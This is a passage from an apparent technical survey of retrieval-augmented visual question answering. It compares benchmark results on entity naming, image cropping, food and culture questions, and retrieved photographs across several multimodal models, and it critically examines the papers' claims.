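The value of text search depends on the name in the same way. Text search added 4.8 points for Qwen without the name and 22.5 with it, and 7.8 and 13.7 points for GPT-5. A search for "Is this sold in South America?" is nearly useless because it doesn't name the product, and a name is of limited use to a model that never learned the fact and can't look it up. Because each step makes the other more valuable, the errors can't be split cleanly between naming and knowledge. One way to estimate each step's contribution is to average its gain over the two possible orders of adding the steps. This gives about 14 points for the name and 11 for text search with GPT-5, and about 17 and 14 with Qwen.

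The fairest version of the researchers' claim starts from the best automatic pipeline, with which GPT-5 answered 62.2% of questions correctly. Given the name and text search, it answered 73.3% correctly. Not having the name therefore accounts for 11.1 points of lost accuracy, and the other 26.7 points are lost even with the name, so by this count the researchers are right that more goes wrong after naming than during it.

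Not all of those 26.7 points are failures of knowledge, though. The researchers read a random sample of 200 wrong answers that the pipeline gave when it used the annotators' crops, and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Qwen 32B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confused the target with something similar | 45% | 20% |
| Missed a target that wasn't prominent | 10% | 5% |
| Right target, missing or wrong fact | 23% | 21% |
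| Incomplete reasoning | 14% | 6% |
| Ambiguous question | 6% | 3% |
| Judge's mistake | 1% | 4% |
| Couldn't tell | 1% | 41% |

This table doesn't support the claim very well. More than half of Qwen's errors were failures to identify the target, compared with 37% for missing facts and poor reasoning together. For GPT-5 the two causes were about equal, at 25% and 27%, and the researchers couldn't classify another 41% of its errors. In one of those, GPT-5 answered "Five" when asked how many generations of a car there had been. The right answer was three, but the one-word answer doesn't show whether GPT-5 misidentified the car or had the wrong number for the right car.

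The hand count and the ladder roughly agree for GPT-5. Misidentifying the target accounts for a quarter of its 37.8 points of errors, or 9.5 points, close to the 11.1 points it gained from being given the name. For Qwen, misidentification accounts for 55% of errors, or about 35 points, but adding the name and text search recovered only 21. Qwen would therefore have missed many of these questions even with the right target, because it lacked the fact needed to answer them.

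Some of the "knowledge" errors are also doubtful. In the published example, the question is when the founder of "this company", Toyota, was born. The reference answer gives a date for Sakichi Toyoda, but GPT-5 gave the birth date of his son Kiichiro, who founded the car company, and added a date for Sakichi. In another example, GPT-5 answered "Herod the Great" when asked who built the fortress of Masada, and the researchers classed this as incomplete reasoning because the reference also mentions an earlier king. Both answers seem acceptable. If such cases are common, the real loss after naming is smaller than 26.7 points.

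However, the 73.3% may overstate how well text search works, because questions that contain the name are unusually well suited to Meta's web index. The rewritten questions also omit the photograph, so part of the gain could come from the model no longer having to recall a fact from a picture.

*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (November 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It tested four reasoning models with 9 to 30 billion parameters on the 1,257 test questions of ViQuAE. Most of their errors seemed to come from failing to recognise the entity, and once they had its name, they answered most of these questions correctly.

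Both findings can be true because the questions differ. ViQuAE includes questions such as who betrayed a man for 30 pieces of silver, and such facts appear many times in training data. A question about whether a particular SUV is on sale in South America needs a fact that few web pages state. PaLM's results on Encyclopedic-VQA, where providing the article helped four times as much as providing the name, fit the second case. So the main bottleneck depends on how obscure the facts are, and a benchmark's choice of questions largely determines it.

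### Cropping before an image search

An image retriever turns the whole photograph into one vector. If the car fills a tenth of the picture, much of that vector encodes the road, the shopfronts and the other cars, and the closest pictures in the index may show streets. Cropping to the car before the search removes most of this background.

In Oh's pipeline, Grounding DINO picks out the region the question refers to, and CLIP searches with that region. A text search then uses the question together with the names and facts from the image results. The multimodal model then receives everything, including the original photograph, so it keeps the surrounding clues that helped it with naming.

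CLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer retriever that can take text along with the image, were tested on how often they returned the right entity.

| Query | CLIP, recall@1 | CLIP, recall@10 | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, recall@1 | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 15.0% | 31.9% | 22.1% | 43.0% |
| Automatic crop | 17.4% | 36.1% | | |
| Annotators' crop | 20.3% | 41.8% | 31.3% | 51.9% |
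| Whole photograph and question | | | 12.6% | 29.8% |

Automatic crops helped CLIP a little under half as much as perfect crops did. Adding the question to the query made the newer retriever much worse, perhaps because words like "sold in South America" pull the query vector away from anything a picture could match. Even with perfect crops, neither retriever found the right entity in its top ten results much more than half the time. The remaining difficulty is telling similar entities apart, which cropping can't fix.

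Cropping helped mainly on the ambiguous questions. With both searches running, the automatic crop raised GPT-5's score on these from 46.4% to 53.9% and Qwen's from 24.5% to 28.0%. But there were fewer than 420 of these questions, and GPT-5 scored 50.9% on them with image search alone, so its 46.4% may have been low partly by chance.

### Species gained, landmarks lost

To see whether cropping helps elsewhere, the researchers added it to EchoSight, a 2024 system by Yan and Xie that finds Wikipedia articles by comparing pictures, and tested the combination on Encyclopedic-VQA.

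| | Recall@1 | Recall@10 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species, whole photograph | 9.0% | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| Species, cropped | 9.6% | 35.8% | 40.3% |
| Landmarks, whole photograph | 18.2% | 49.7% | 44.8% |
| Landmarks, cropped | 14.3% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| All, whole photograph | 13.4% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| All, cropped | 11.8% | 37.6% | 39.5% |

Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on species questions and fell by 6.3 on landmark questions, for a net loss of 2.2 points. If the test used the full dataset of about 5,800 questions, this means about 40 more correct answers on species and 170 fewer on landmarks. The species gain is small enough to be due to chance, but the landmark loss is not.

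These photographs contained little for cropping to remove. Oh's team counts 1.2 to 1.6 objects per image in datasets like this one, compared with 12.5 in CRAG-MM. An animal can still be separated from its background, which is mostly leaves unrelated to the species, but a landmark is often the whole scene. A monastery may include a church, a wall and a hillside, and a detector looking for "this monastery" could keep just the tower, which then looks less like the encyclopedia's picture of the site. Reverse image search, which used the whole photograph, had also helped GPT-4o most on places.

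Oh and colleagues recommend a component that decides, for each photograph and question, whether to crop at all.

### Letting the model choose the region

In *Region-R1*, Hu and Tu (2026) trained such a component for the re-ranking step. The retriever fetches twenty articles using the whole photograph. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model then uses the photograph and the question to either draw a box or leave the image whole, and the system re-sorts the articles by their similarity to the selected region or whole image. Training rewarded the model for boxes that moved the right article up the list, and for leaving the image whole only if the right article was already first.

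| Image used for re-ranking | Encyclopedic-VQA, recall@1 | InfoSeek, recall@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 14.2% | 46.3% |
| Random crop | 1.2% | 10.6% |
| Centre crop | 7.5% | 38.8% |
| Box chosen by the model before training | 15.3% | 54.1% |
| Box chosen by the model after training | 44.7% | 66.5% |

Careless cropping gave worse results than no cropping, as it did on the landmarks. Before training, the model left about 80% of the photographs uncropped, so its cropping had little effect on Encyclopedic-VQA.

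The 30-point gain from learned crops is surprisingly large, since most photographs in that dataset show one thing and even perfect crops raised recall@1 by only 5 to 9 points on cluttered smart-glasses photographs. Hu and Tu warn that the model may have adapted to the one similarity measure it trained against, and that its crops may not transfer to others. They measured only the ranking of articles, so the effect on answers is unknown.

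Cropping has improved answers less where most photographs show a single subject. In *DeepMMSearch-R1*, Narayan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a short description of the object to look up. Grounding DINO crops the image to that object, and the crop is used for a web image search. Cropping added an average of 1.75 points over six datasets. After a further round of training that rewarded correct answers, the model used cropped searches less often (down 37% on one dataset and 35% on another), yet its average accuracy rose from 56.2% to 57.1%. The first version had often cropped when it didn't need to.

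Kim's team at Meta found the same split between kinds of photograph. Their model answered 24.6% of InfoSeek questions correctly when it searched with the whole image and 24.9% when it could also search by region and by text. On CRAG-MM, the added search options raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.9%. Some of that rise came from searching more than once, as the model reached 32.1% when limited to one search and 35.8% when allowed two. The added options took about a third of a second more per question.

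Much larger gains appear on benchmarks that need a chain of searches. In *Vision-DeepResearch*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to search with several crops of the same photograph at different scales, then tested it with various combinations of its tools turned off.

| Tools available | VDR-Bench | MMSearch-Plus | BrowseComp-VL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
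| None | 4.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Whole-image search | 11.8% | 10.0% | 26.1% | 16.0% |
| Cropped image search | 15.4% | 22.7% | 30.8% | 23.0% |
| Whole-image and text search | 16.0% | 23.5% | 48.4% | 29.3% |
| Cropped image and text search | 37.8% | 28.5% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The first column shows the same pattern as the GPT-5 and Qwen results. On VDR-Bench, cropping added 3.6 points without text search and 21.8 with it, because the crop supplies the name that text search needs. On BrowseComp-VL, whole-image search alone lowered the score slightly. The comparison somewhat favours the last row, because the researchers trained the model to use crops and text search together, and some of them also built VDR-Bench.

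*VistaHop* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 questions that each require a model to inspect several parts of a picture and follow long chains of evidence. About three-quarters take at least ten steps, and the researchers rewrote or discarded any that a model could answer without the picture. The best of the seven models they tested, SenseNova-MARS-32B, answered 26.3% correctly.

In all of these systems, searching with the crop can return the wrong thing. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) instructs the model to compare the thumbnail of each search result with the region it searched for, and to treat results that don't match as unreliable. This checks for the most common error in Qwen's wrong answers, which was mistaking the target for something that looks like it.

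## Food and culture: when larger models lose

In the smart-glasses test, GPT-5 gained far more from image search than the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-32B did. But on multiple-choice questions about food and culture, retrieval usually helps small models and adds little to large ones or lowers their scores. The main evidence is *M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025), which tested eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on more than 80,000 questions in 42 languages. Most of the questions are about food, the category in which reverse image search seemed to turn some of GPT-4o's right answers wrong.

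### The questions

The food questions come from *WorldCuisines* (Winata, Hudi and colleagues, 2024). It covers 2,414 dishes, with 6,045 photographs. The dishes come from lists on English Wikipedia, and each has its own article and belongs to a particular culture, which rules out ice cream. The questions ask what a dish is called or where it comes from. A naming question may also mention the right country or a misleading detail, such as lunch at a Korean restaurant before a question about eggs Benedict. The wrong options are the dishes whose names and descriptions are closest to those of the right one.

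Native speakers translated the question templates into 30 languages and dialects, so the 60,000 test questions reuse four sets of about 500 photographs. A change of a point or two is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the questions were independent.

The other dataset, CVQA, has over 10,000 questions from 30 countries on subjects such as vehicles, people, sports, traditions and, again, food.

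Both tests are multiple-choice, so a blind guess is right a fifth to a quarter of the time. Retrieval also adds less when the right dish name is already among the options. In the tests by Winata and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the right name from the options 88.5% of the time closed-book, but produced it without options only 21.9% of the time.

### Two ways to search, and two oracles

Anugraha's team built a separate Wikipedia collection for each dataset, with 223,468 articles for food and 306,794 for CVQA. They gathered the articles by searching with both the questions and the correct answers, in English and in the question's language. The right article is therefore probably in the collection, which makes retrieval easier than it would be in real use.

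The text-only system has Qwen2.5-VL-72B write a caption for the photograph, then searches with the caption and the question. The image-and-text system encodes the photograph and the question together, as ReT-2 does, using either mmE5 (11 billion parameters) or B3 (7 billion). Every system returns five passages.

One example is a photograph of yellow rice. The closed-book and text-only systems gave wrong answers such as "Yellow Rice" and "Biryani". With image-and-text retrieval, the system found a passage on lemon rice, an Indian breakfast dish, and the model correctly answered "Chitranna". A text search relies only on a caption, which can omit the details that distinguish lemon rice from other yellow rice. Even with the passage, the model had to connect "lemon rice" with its South Indian name.

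The food oracle is the dish description from *WorldCuisines*, which deliberately leaves out the dish's name and origin. CVQA has no reference passages, so its oracle is a caption that Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote after seeing the correct answer. Models scored 94% to 99% with that caption, though it nearly gives them the answer. The paper treats the 20- to 30-point gap between this oracle and real retrieval as a sign of poor retrieval, but some of the gap surely comes from the leaked answer.

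### Accuracy by model size

The table compares closed-book accuracy with accuracy using mmE5, the better of the two image-and-text encoders.

| Model (billions of parameters) | CVQA, closed-book | CVQA, retrieval | Net gain | Food, closed-book | Food, retrieval | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3) | 56.3% | 63.6% | +7.3 | 46.2% | 51.1% | +4.9 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 59.2% | 65.0% | +5.7 | 48.3% | 52.7% | +4.5 |
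| Qwen3-VL (4) | 58.5% | 62.0% | +3.5 | 47.2% | 45.9% | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7) | 62.3% | 67.1% | +4.8 | 53.9% | 56.0% | +2.2 |
| Pangea (7) | 49.0% | 61.9% | +12.9 | 47.1% | 51.0% | +3.9 |
| Qwen3-VL (8) | 64.1% | 66.2% | +2.1 | 53.8% | 51.1% | −2.7 |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 69.4% | 70.0% | +0.6 | 62.5% | 59.5% | −3.0 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 74.3% | 72.6% | −1.8 | 66.2% | 63.8% | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL (30) | 72.3% | 74.4% | +2.0 | 65.5% | 65.7% | +0.1 |
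| Qwen2.5-VL (32) | 68.8% | 71.7% | +3.0 | 60.0% | 62.9% | +2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72) | 73.5% | 72.0% | −1.5 | 65.1% | 63.7% | −1.5 |

Anugraha and colleagues separate smaller from larger models at 14 billion parameters. On CVQA, the seven models below that size gained 5.3 points on average with retrieval, and the four above it gained 0.4. The difference is much less clear on food, where the smaller models gained 1.2 points on average and the larger ones lost 0.2. Three of the seven smaller models lost accuracy on food, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen gained. Every model gained less on food than on CVQA except the largest Qwen, whose two results were almost identical.

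Size seems to matter mainly because larger models know more. Pangea and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen are the same size, but Pangea scored 13 points lower on CVQA without retrieval and gained 8 points more from it. Retrieval also narrowed the range of CVQA scores from 49–74% to 62–74%, much as the search page had brought the three GPT-4 models' scores closer together.

These gains depend on the encoder. With B3, accuracy fell in 21 of the 22 comparisons. With caption search, it fell in all 22, by 2 to 8 points on CVQA and 6 to 13 on food. According to one figure caption in the paper, retrieval improves on the closed-book score for every model and size, but the paper's detailed tables contradict this.

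### Correction rate and harm rate

The paper also follows individual answers. Its correction rate is the percentage of wrong closed-book answers that retrieval makes right. Its "correctness retention" is the percentage of right answers that stay right, so 100 minus that figure is a harm rate. If *a* is the closed-book accuracy as a fraction, *C* the correction rate and *H* the harm rate, then

net gain = (1 − *a*) × *C* − *a* × *H*.

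Suppose retrieval corrects 40% of every model's wrong answers and makes 15% of its right ones wrong. These rates are hypothetical, but the accuracies below are from CVQA. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma, right 59.2% of the time, would gain 16.3 points and lose 8.9, a net gain of 7.4. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma, right 74.3% of the time, would gain 10.3 and lose 11.2, a net loss of 0.9. The larger model would lose accuracy even if it used the same search results equally well, because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose. It would break even only if the correction rate were 2.9 times the rate at which right answers become wrong. For Pangea, the two rates only need to be about equal.

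Both rates varied with the quality of the passages. A model graded each set of passages from 1 (irrelevant or misleading) to 5 (clearly confirms the correct answer).

| Relevance of the passages, CVQA | Right answers kept | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 40–60% | 40–60% | few |
| Highest | 95–100% | 0–5% | 80–90% |

Even the best passages left 10% to 20% of the errors uncorrected. The researchers conclude that correcting a wrong answer is harder than preserving a right one.

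The harm rate for poor passages probably overstates how much damage the passages do. On a multiple-choice test, some right answers are lucky guesses, which can become wrong on a second attempt whatever the passages contain. Lucky guesses are likely to be most common on obscure subjects, where retrieval also does worst. The passage grades are also imperfect, agreeing fairly well with five human raters for mmE5's passages (a kappa of 0.66) but only moderately for B3's (0.43).

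Anugraha and colleagues also found that the largest models kept more of their right answers when the passages were poor but corrected fewer of their wrong ones when the passages were good. They take this to mean that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on outside evidence.

The food oracle results are evidence against a strong version of that claim. When given the written description of the dish, the four largest models gained 12.1 to 14.5 points and the seven smaller ones gained 8.9 to 14.8. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen corrected 42% of its errors this way, compared with 21% for the 3-billion-parameter version. Large models evidently use good text about food when they have it. Their losses with real retrieval come at least partly from the quality of the passages and from their higher accuracy without retrieval, which leaves more correct answers that retrieval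 can turn into wrong ones.

*WorldCuisines* doesn't show large models resisting bad text either. When the question included a misleading place or cuisine, Qwen2-VL, an older Qwen family, scored 2.0 points lower with 2 billion parameters, 8.0 lower with 7 billion and 11.8 lower with 72 billion. The comparison is rough because the photographs differ between the two versions of the test. GPT-4o, another large model, scored 6.2 points lower.

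### Questions and evidence in other languages

To test the effect of language, Anugraha's team translated the instructions around each question from English into the question's own language. On food questions, scores fell by an average of 1.3 points for ten of the eleven models and by 10.5 points for Pangea, although its developers had trained it specifically on many languages and cultures. The losses were largest for languages with little training text, such as Amharic, Telugu and Oromo, where they often exceeded 5 points.

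Translating the oracle text from English into the question's language did more damage, lowering food accuracy by an average of 5.7 points. Pangea lost 14.5 points, nearly all it had gained from the English description. The largest drop was 32.4 points, for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on CVQA questions in low-resource languages. Smaller models lost less, apparently because they tended to revert to English anyway.

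Some of the damage could come from the translations, which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote and annotators checked. Only the oracle text was translated, so the effect on real retrieved passages is an inference. If the effect carries over, it is a problem for questions about regional food, because the fullest article on a Yoruba dish may well be in Yoruba.

### A second test with human-ranked articles

*RAVENEA* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) pairs the photographs from 2,331 CVQA questions with Wikipedia articles that people judged for relevance. A text search proposed ten articles per photograph, and annotators decided whether each one matched the photograph's country and topic and whether the photograph showed the article's subject. The full collection, which also includes photographs for a captioning task, covers eight countries and has 11,396 articles. For 26% of the Mexican photographs and 20%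 of the Korean ones, annotators added an article that the search had missed, which suggests that automatic search covers some cultures much worse than others.

Seven retrievers re-ranked the proposed articles. The best, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the human judgments, put a relevant article first for 72.1% of photographs, compared with 60.9% for ordinary CLIP. The answering models then received the first 256 words of the top article. Their average accuracy rose 3.9 to 6.2 points above the closed-book score with the four retrievers that put a relevant article first more than half the time, and stayed within about a point of it with the other three.

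The version that Li, Yuan and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 covers fifteen answering models, and a fuller one covers seventeen. Both give an average gain of about 6 points. These are some of the seventeen, with the fine-tuned CLIP as retriever:

| Model | Closed-book | With retrieval | Net gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.8% | 69.4% | +31.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | 64.1% | 76.1% | +12.0 |
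| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 69.9% | +17.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 62.7% | 50.2% | −12.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 71.3% | 81.3% | +10.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.4% | 79.9% | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.3% | 82.3% | −1.0 |
| InternVL3-78B | 84.2% | 85.2% | +1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.6% | 86.1% | −0.5 |

The gains are uneven, which the average obscures. Three models (the first and third in the table, and Phi-4-Multimodal at +26.8) account for more than 70% of the total gain, and the median gain is 2.9 points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 209 questions, so GPT-4.1's loss would be one question. For the large models, the safe conclusion is that retrieval made no visible difference.

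A control condition shows that the gains come from the articles' content. The average for twelve of the models rose from 66.0% to 71.2% with the fine-tuned CLIP's articles, but fell to 60.6% with articles about unrelated countries and to 62.3% with strings of random letters. Longer extracts, or three articles instead of one, rarely improved on the first 256 words.

*RAVENEA* supports the relation between model size and gain from retrieval that *M4-RAG* found, although the two tests aren't independent, since both draw on CVQA. It provides less evidence about food because it reports accuracy by country and not by category, even though 402 of its photographs show cuisine, second only to architecture with 403.

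The relation between model size and the benefit of retrieval does not necessarily hold for every kind of question. On the smart-glasses questions, GPT-5 still made many errors without retrieval, which left room for improvement, and it had to produce its own answers. A small model benefits from retrieval only if it can use the retrieved material, and Idefics2 had trouble even reading Google's results page.

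### Why food is hard to retrieve for

One possible reason is that dishes look alike. *SIMMER* (2026), which matches food photographs to recipes, includes an example in which both it and an older system fail on a plain macaroni and cheese because the collection holds so many similar pictures. *M4-RAG* has broader but indirect evidence. When the search for passages used a human-written description of the dish, only five of the eleven models beat their closed-book food score, none by more than 2 points, although reading the same description directly had helped every model by at least 8.9. An accurate description that doesn't name the dish apparently leads to passages about other dishes, but the paper doesn't report how often a retriever returned the wrong dish, or whether that dish looked like the right one.

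The models' own mistakes weaken the look-alike explanation. *World in a Frame* (2025) examined 100 wrong dish names from each of two models. The named dish resembled the pictured one in 25 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, such as a vanilla cake it called a Gugelhupf, but in only 2 of InternVL3-8B's. Most errors named completely different foods. However, this test involved no retrieval, and an image retriever is likely to make more look-alike errors than a model because it ranks by visual similarity.

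Even the right article may not help if the model can't tell similar concepts apart. *CROPE* (2024), which tested models that are now old, found that most open models failed to use supplied text and pictures about culture-specific concepts unless the things they had to compare were very different.

Names that vary by region are another plausible obstacle. Winata and colleagues point out that "jelly" is a fruit spread in the United States and a gelatin dessert in Britain, and that many cultures have their own names for similar dumplings. They collected alternative names for their dishes, mostly from other language editions of Wikipedia, and accept them as answers. The lemon rice example involves such a pair of names. None of these papers tests whether retrieval does worse on dishes with several names, and the translation experiments in *M4-RAG* changed whole passages, so they can't isolate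 the effect of names.

The best-supported explanation is that large models already know many of the dishes. Qwen2-VL's closed-book accuracy on naming dishes from a list rose from 41.7% with 2 billion parameters to 61.5% with 7 billion and 74.2% with 72 billion. The models with the highest closed-book scores generally gained least from retrieval. But neither paper separates common dishes from rare ones, so it is unknown whether a large model would still gain on the rare ones, as SnapNTell's results for obscure entities suggest.

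Models also identify a dish's regional cuisine more accurately from its name than from a photograph. In *CulturalMenuBench*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to assign Chinese dishes to regional cuisines, with four options. GPT-5 was right 58.2% of the time given only the photograph and 69.8% given only the name. Two other large models were 7.4 and 17.5 points more accurate with the name than with the photograph, and adding the name to the photograph raised accuracy by 10 to 14 points. Average accuracy on photographs was 78.4% for Sichuan dishes, which are often red with chilli oil, and 18.8% for Anhui dishes, which have few distinctive markers. So large models can still benefit from a retriever that supplies the right name, at least for dishes whose colour doesn't indicate their cuisine.

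## Retrieved photographs instead of text

An article on lemon rice can give the dish's name and the region it comes from, but few articles describe the underside of a particular moth's wing or what a car looks like from above. A photograph may show these details. Image search can help a model name what is pictured, as it did for GPT-4o with buildings, but in the experiments below the model has to find the answer in the retrieved photographs.

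### Awkward views and altered objects

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built *MRAG-Bench* to collect questions for which another picture helps more than text. Its 1,353 multiple-choice questions, usually with four options, cover nine scenarios. In four of them, the subject is hard to see because of an odd angle, a tight crop, distance or an obstruction. In another four, the subject itself has changed, as with an unfinished building, a damaged car, a keyboard missing a key or spoiled fruit. The ninth asks which region of the world an object comes from.

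The researchers tested 14 models with the question's photograph alone, then with the five pictures that CLIP ranked highest, then with five correct pictures that people had chosen. For questions about missing parts, they supplied one picture instead of five. People took the same test. A random guess is right 24.8% of the time.

| | No pictures | Retrieved pictures | Correct pictures | Net gain, retrieved | Net gain, correct |
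|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.5% | 61.4% | 71.6% | +22.9 | +33.2 |
| GPT-4o | 68.7% | 69.0% | 74.5% | +0.3 | +5.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 61.7% | 65.9% | 71.4% | +4.2 | +9.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.9% | 63.6% | 71.1% | +3.7 | +11.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 59.0% | 62.9% | +1.7 | +5.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 53.3% | 50.1% | 59.0% | −3.2 | +5.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 49.7% | 41.8% | 56.3% | −7.9 | +6.6 |
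| Pixtral 12B | 48.0% | 46.0% | 59.3% | −2.0 | +11.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 43.4% | 34.7% | 50.3% | −8.7 | +6.9 |

All 14 models improved when given correct pictures. With retrieved pictures, the four proprietary models improved slightly and nine of the ten open models did worse, so the open models mainly had trouble ignoring wrong pictures. One question asks for the exact version of a Chevrolet Silverado, and only two of the five retrieved pictures show the right one. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, an open model, answered correctly without retrieval but switched to a wrong version when given these pictures. With the same pictures, Gemini Pro changed its wrong answer to the right one.

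The averages below, worked out from the paper's scores, give the net gain from retrieved pictures in each scenario.

| Scenario | Example | People | Four proprietary models | Ten open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | a car from above | +37.3 | +3.3 | −5.7 |
| Partial view | one part of a car | +25.2 | +5.5 | −8.3 |
| Distance | a horse far from the camera | +27.5 | −1.2 | −7.3 |
| Obstruction | a half-hidden dog | +21.3 | +4.6 | −4.7 |
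| Change over time | an unfinished building | +32.9 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| Damage | a dented car | +24.5 | +2.6 | −3.9 |
| Missing part | a keyboard without one key | +19.6 | −11.7 | −5.3 |
| Biological change | a fruit gone off | +8.8 | +1.7 | +4.5 |
| Region of origin | a household object | +9.2 | +10.3 | −0.4 |

The proprietary models had their worst results on questions about missing parts. With the correct picture, 11 of the 14 models did worse than with none, while people's score rose from 58.8% to 83.3%. A person can compare the incomplete keyboard with the complete one. The models may have mixed them up and described the complete one, though nobody tested this. GPT-4o's apparent loss of 21 points is doubtful, because its closed-book score of 47.62% doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 102 questions. The other three proprietary models lost 8.5 points on average.

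No model lost accuracy on biological change. Any picture of a mouldy strawberry shows what mould on a strawberry looks like, so retrieving a slightly wrong photograph probably matters less there than with car models. The proprietary models' gain on regions came largely from Gemini Pro, which rose by 24.2 points.

### How far people and models really differ

Hu's team stresses that people gained 33.2 points from correct pictures and GPT-4o only 5.8. Part of the difference is that people started much lower and had more errors to correct. As a share of the errors made without pictures, the net gain was 54% for people, 28% for Claude and 19% for GPT-4o. By this measure, people still used the pictures better, but their gain was about three times GPT-4o's, compared with nearly six times in raw points, and about twice Claude's. GPT-4o's remaining errors may also have been on harder questions, and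 its final score of 74.5% was still higher than people's.

Hu and colleagues state in their summary that all the models gained more from pictures than from text, but they made that comparison on only two models.

| Added to the question | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.5% | 57.2% |
| Retrieved Wikipedia text | 38.0% | 56.6% |
| Retrieved pictures | 40.4% | 59.0% |
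| Correct text | 41.1% | 59.0% |
| Correct pictures | 53.0% | 62.9% |
| Correct text and pictures | 47.8% | 65.1% |

Pictures did beat text for both. Adding correct text to correct pictures helped GPT-4 Turbo and cost LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave about half its gain.

The number of pictures mattered less than their quality. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave gained 5.6 points from one correct picture and scored highest with ten. Across four retrievers, its accuracy rose with recall@5 (a correlation of 0.95, from four data points).

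### The same questions in 2026

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Oriented Visual Evidence Selection for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran the benchmark on five newer open models. They argue that the most similar picture is often not the most useful one. In their example, a dog with its tongue out matches a dog of a different breed that also has its tongue out.

Their alternative is simple. A model with about 2 billion parameters receives the question and one candidate picture, and the prompt asks whether the picture is helpful for answering. The system ranks the candidates by how strongly the model favours the word "True", and the larger model sees only the best few. With five pictures the results were:

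| Model | No pictures | Ranked by CLIP | Ranked by helpfulness | Correct pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4% | 60.6% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 58.0% | 61.0% | 66.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.8% | 58.2% | 63.9% | 59.4% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 59.1% | 58.0% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 42.9% | 42.7% | 46.9% | 47.6% |

These models lost little or nothing when given the pictures CLIP chose, unlike most of the open models in the original test. But Luo's team had put correct pictures into every pool of candidates, which made retrieval easier than in real use. Gemma did better with pictures that the small model chose than with those people chose, which suggests that what people consider good evidence doesn't always suit the model.

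*SieveVL* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) left the pools as CLIP returned them. For 597 of the 1,353 questions, none of CLIP's first five pictures was correct. On those questions, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 50.1% without pictures and 48.1% with CLIP's first three. The loss of 12 questions is small, considering that every picture was wrong.

Across all questions, the Qwen model scored 57.1% with CLIP's pictures and 59.0% after Peng's own small model re-ranked them. The standard form of Luo's selector scored 58.3% in the same test, 1.2 points above CLIP. It had beaten CLIP by 7 points on Qwen3-VL-8B with the planted pictures. The planting probably explains much of the difference between these gains, because re-ranking cannot recover a picture that the search never returned. It may not explain all of the difference, because Luo and colleagues report stable results in pools of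 retrieved pictures alone, and the two tests used different answering models.

### The right species in the wrong pose

Most questions in MRAG-Bench ask what something is. The 400 questions in *Visual-RAG* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2025) instead name the species and ask about a visible feature, such as the colour of the anthers of rescuegrass, a pasture grass. They come without a photograph, and all are about animals, plants and other organisms.

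Most photographs of rescuegrass don't show its anthers, which are visible only briefly while the grass is in flower. Similarly, a moth at rest hides the underside of its wings, and a picture of the adult doesn't show the caterpillar. Wu's team deliberately chose features like these. OpenAI's o1 model drafted questions about details missing from the Wikipedia description, people filtered the questions, and annotators then marked which photographs showed the feature. The team kept a question only if at least one photograph, but fewer than 20% of them, showed the feature. On average, about 14 of a species' 200 to 300 photographs were useful.

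CLIP searched only photographs of the correct species, because searching all 2.7 million in the source collection would have been much harder. Even so, recall@1 was only 26.1%, recall@5 was 52.7% and recall@20 was 72.7%. CLIP is much better at matching a species name such as "rescuegrass" than a plant part such as "anthers".

GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit, so the percentages below are average scores.

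| Photographs supplied | Qwen2-VL-7B | Llama 3.2 11B | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 35.8% | 47.2% | 42.8% | 42.4% |
| One that shows the feature | 43.2% | 41.5% | 37.7% | 18.6% | 32.2% |
| One that doesn't | 33.3% | 31.6% | 16.6% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| First retrieved | 39.2% | 34.6% | 28.1% | 19.4% | 18.5% |
| First 5 retrieved | 40.2% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 45.4% | 30.9% |
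| First 10 retrieved | 39.0% | 37.2% | 44.0% | 48.4% | 38.8% |
| First 20 retrieved | 40.8% | not tested | 47.6% | 53.2% | 42.2% |
| One useful among 10 | 39.2% | 34.5% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 37.6% |

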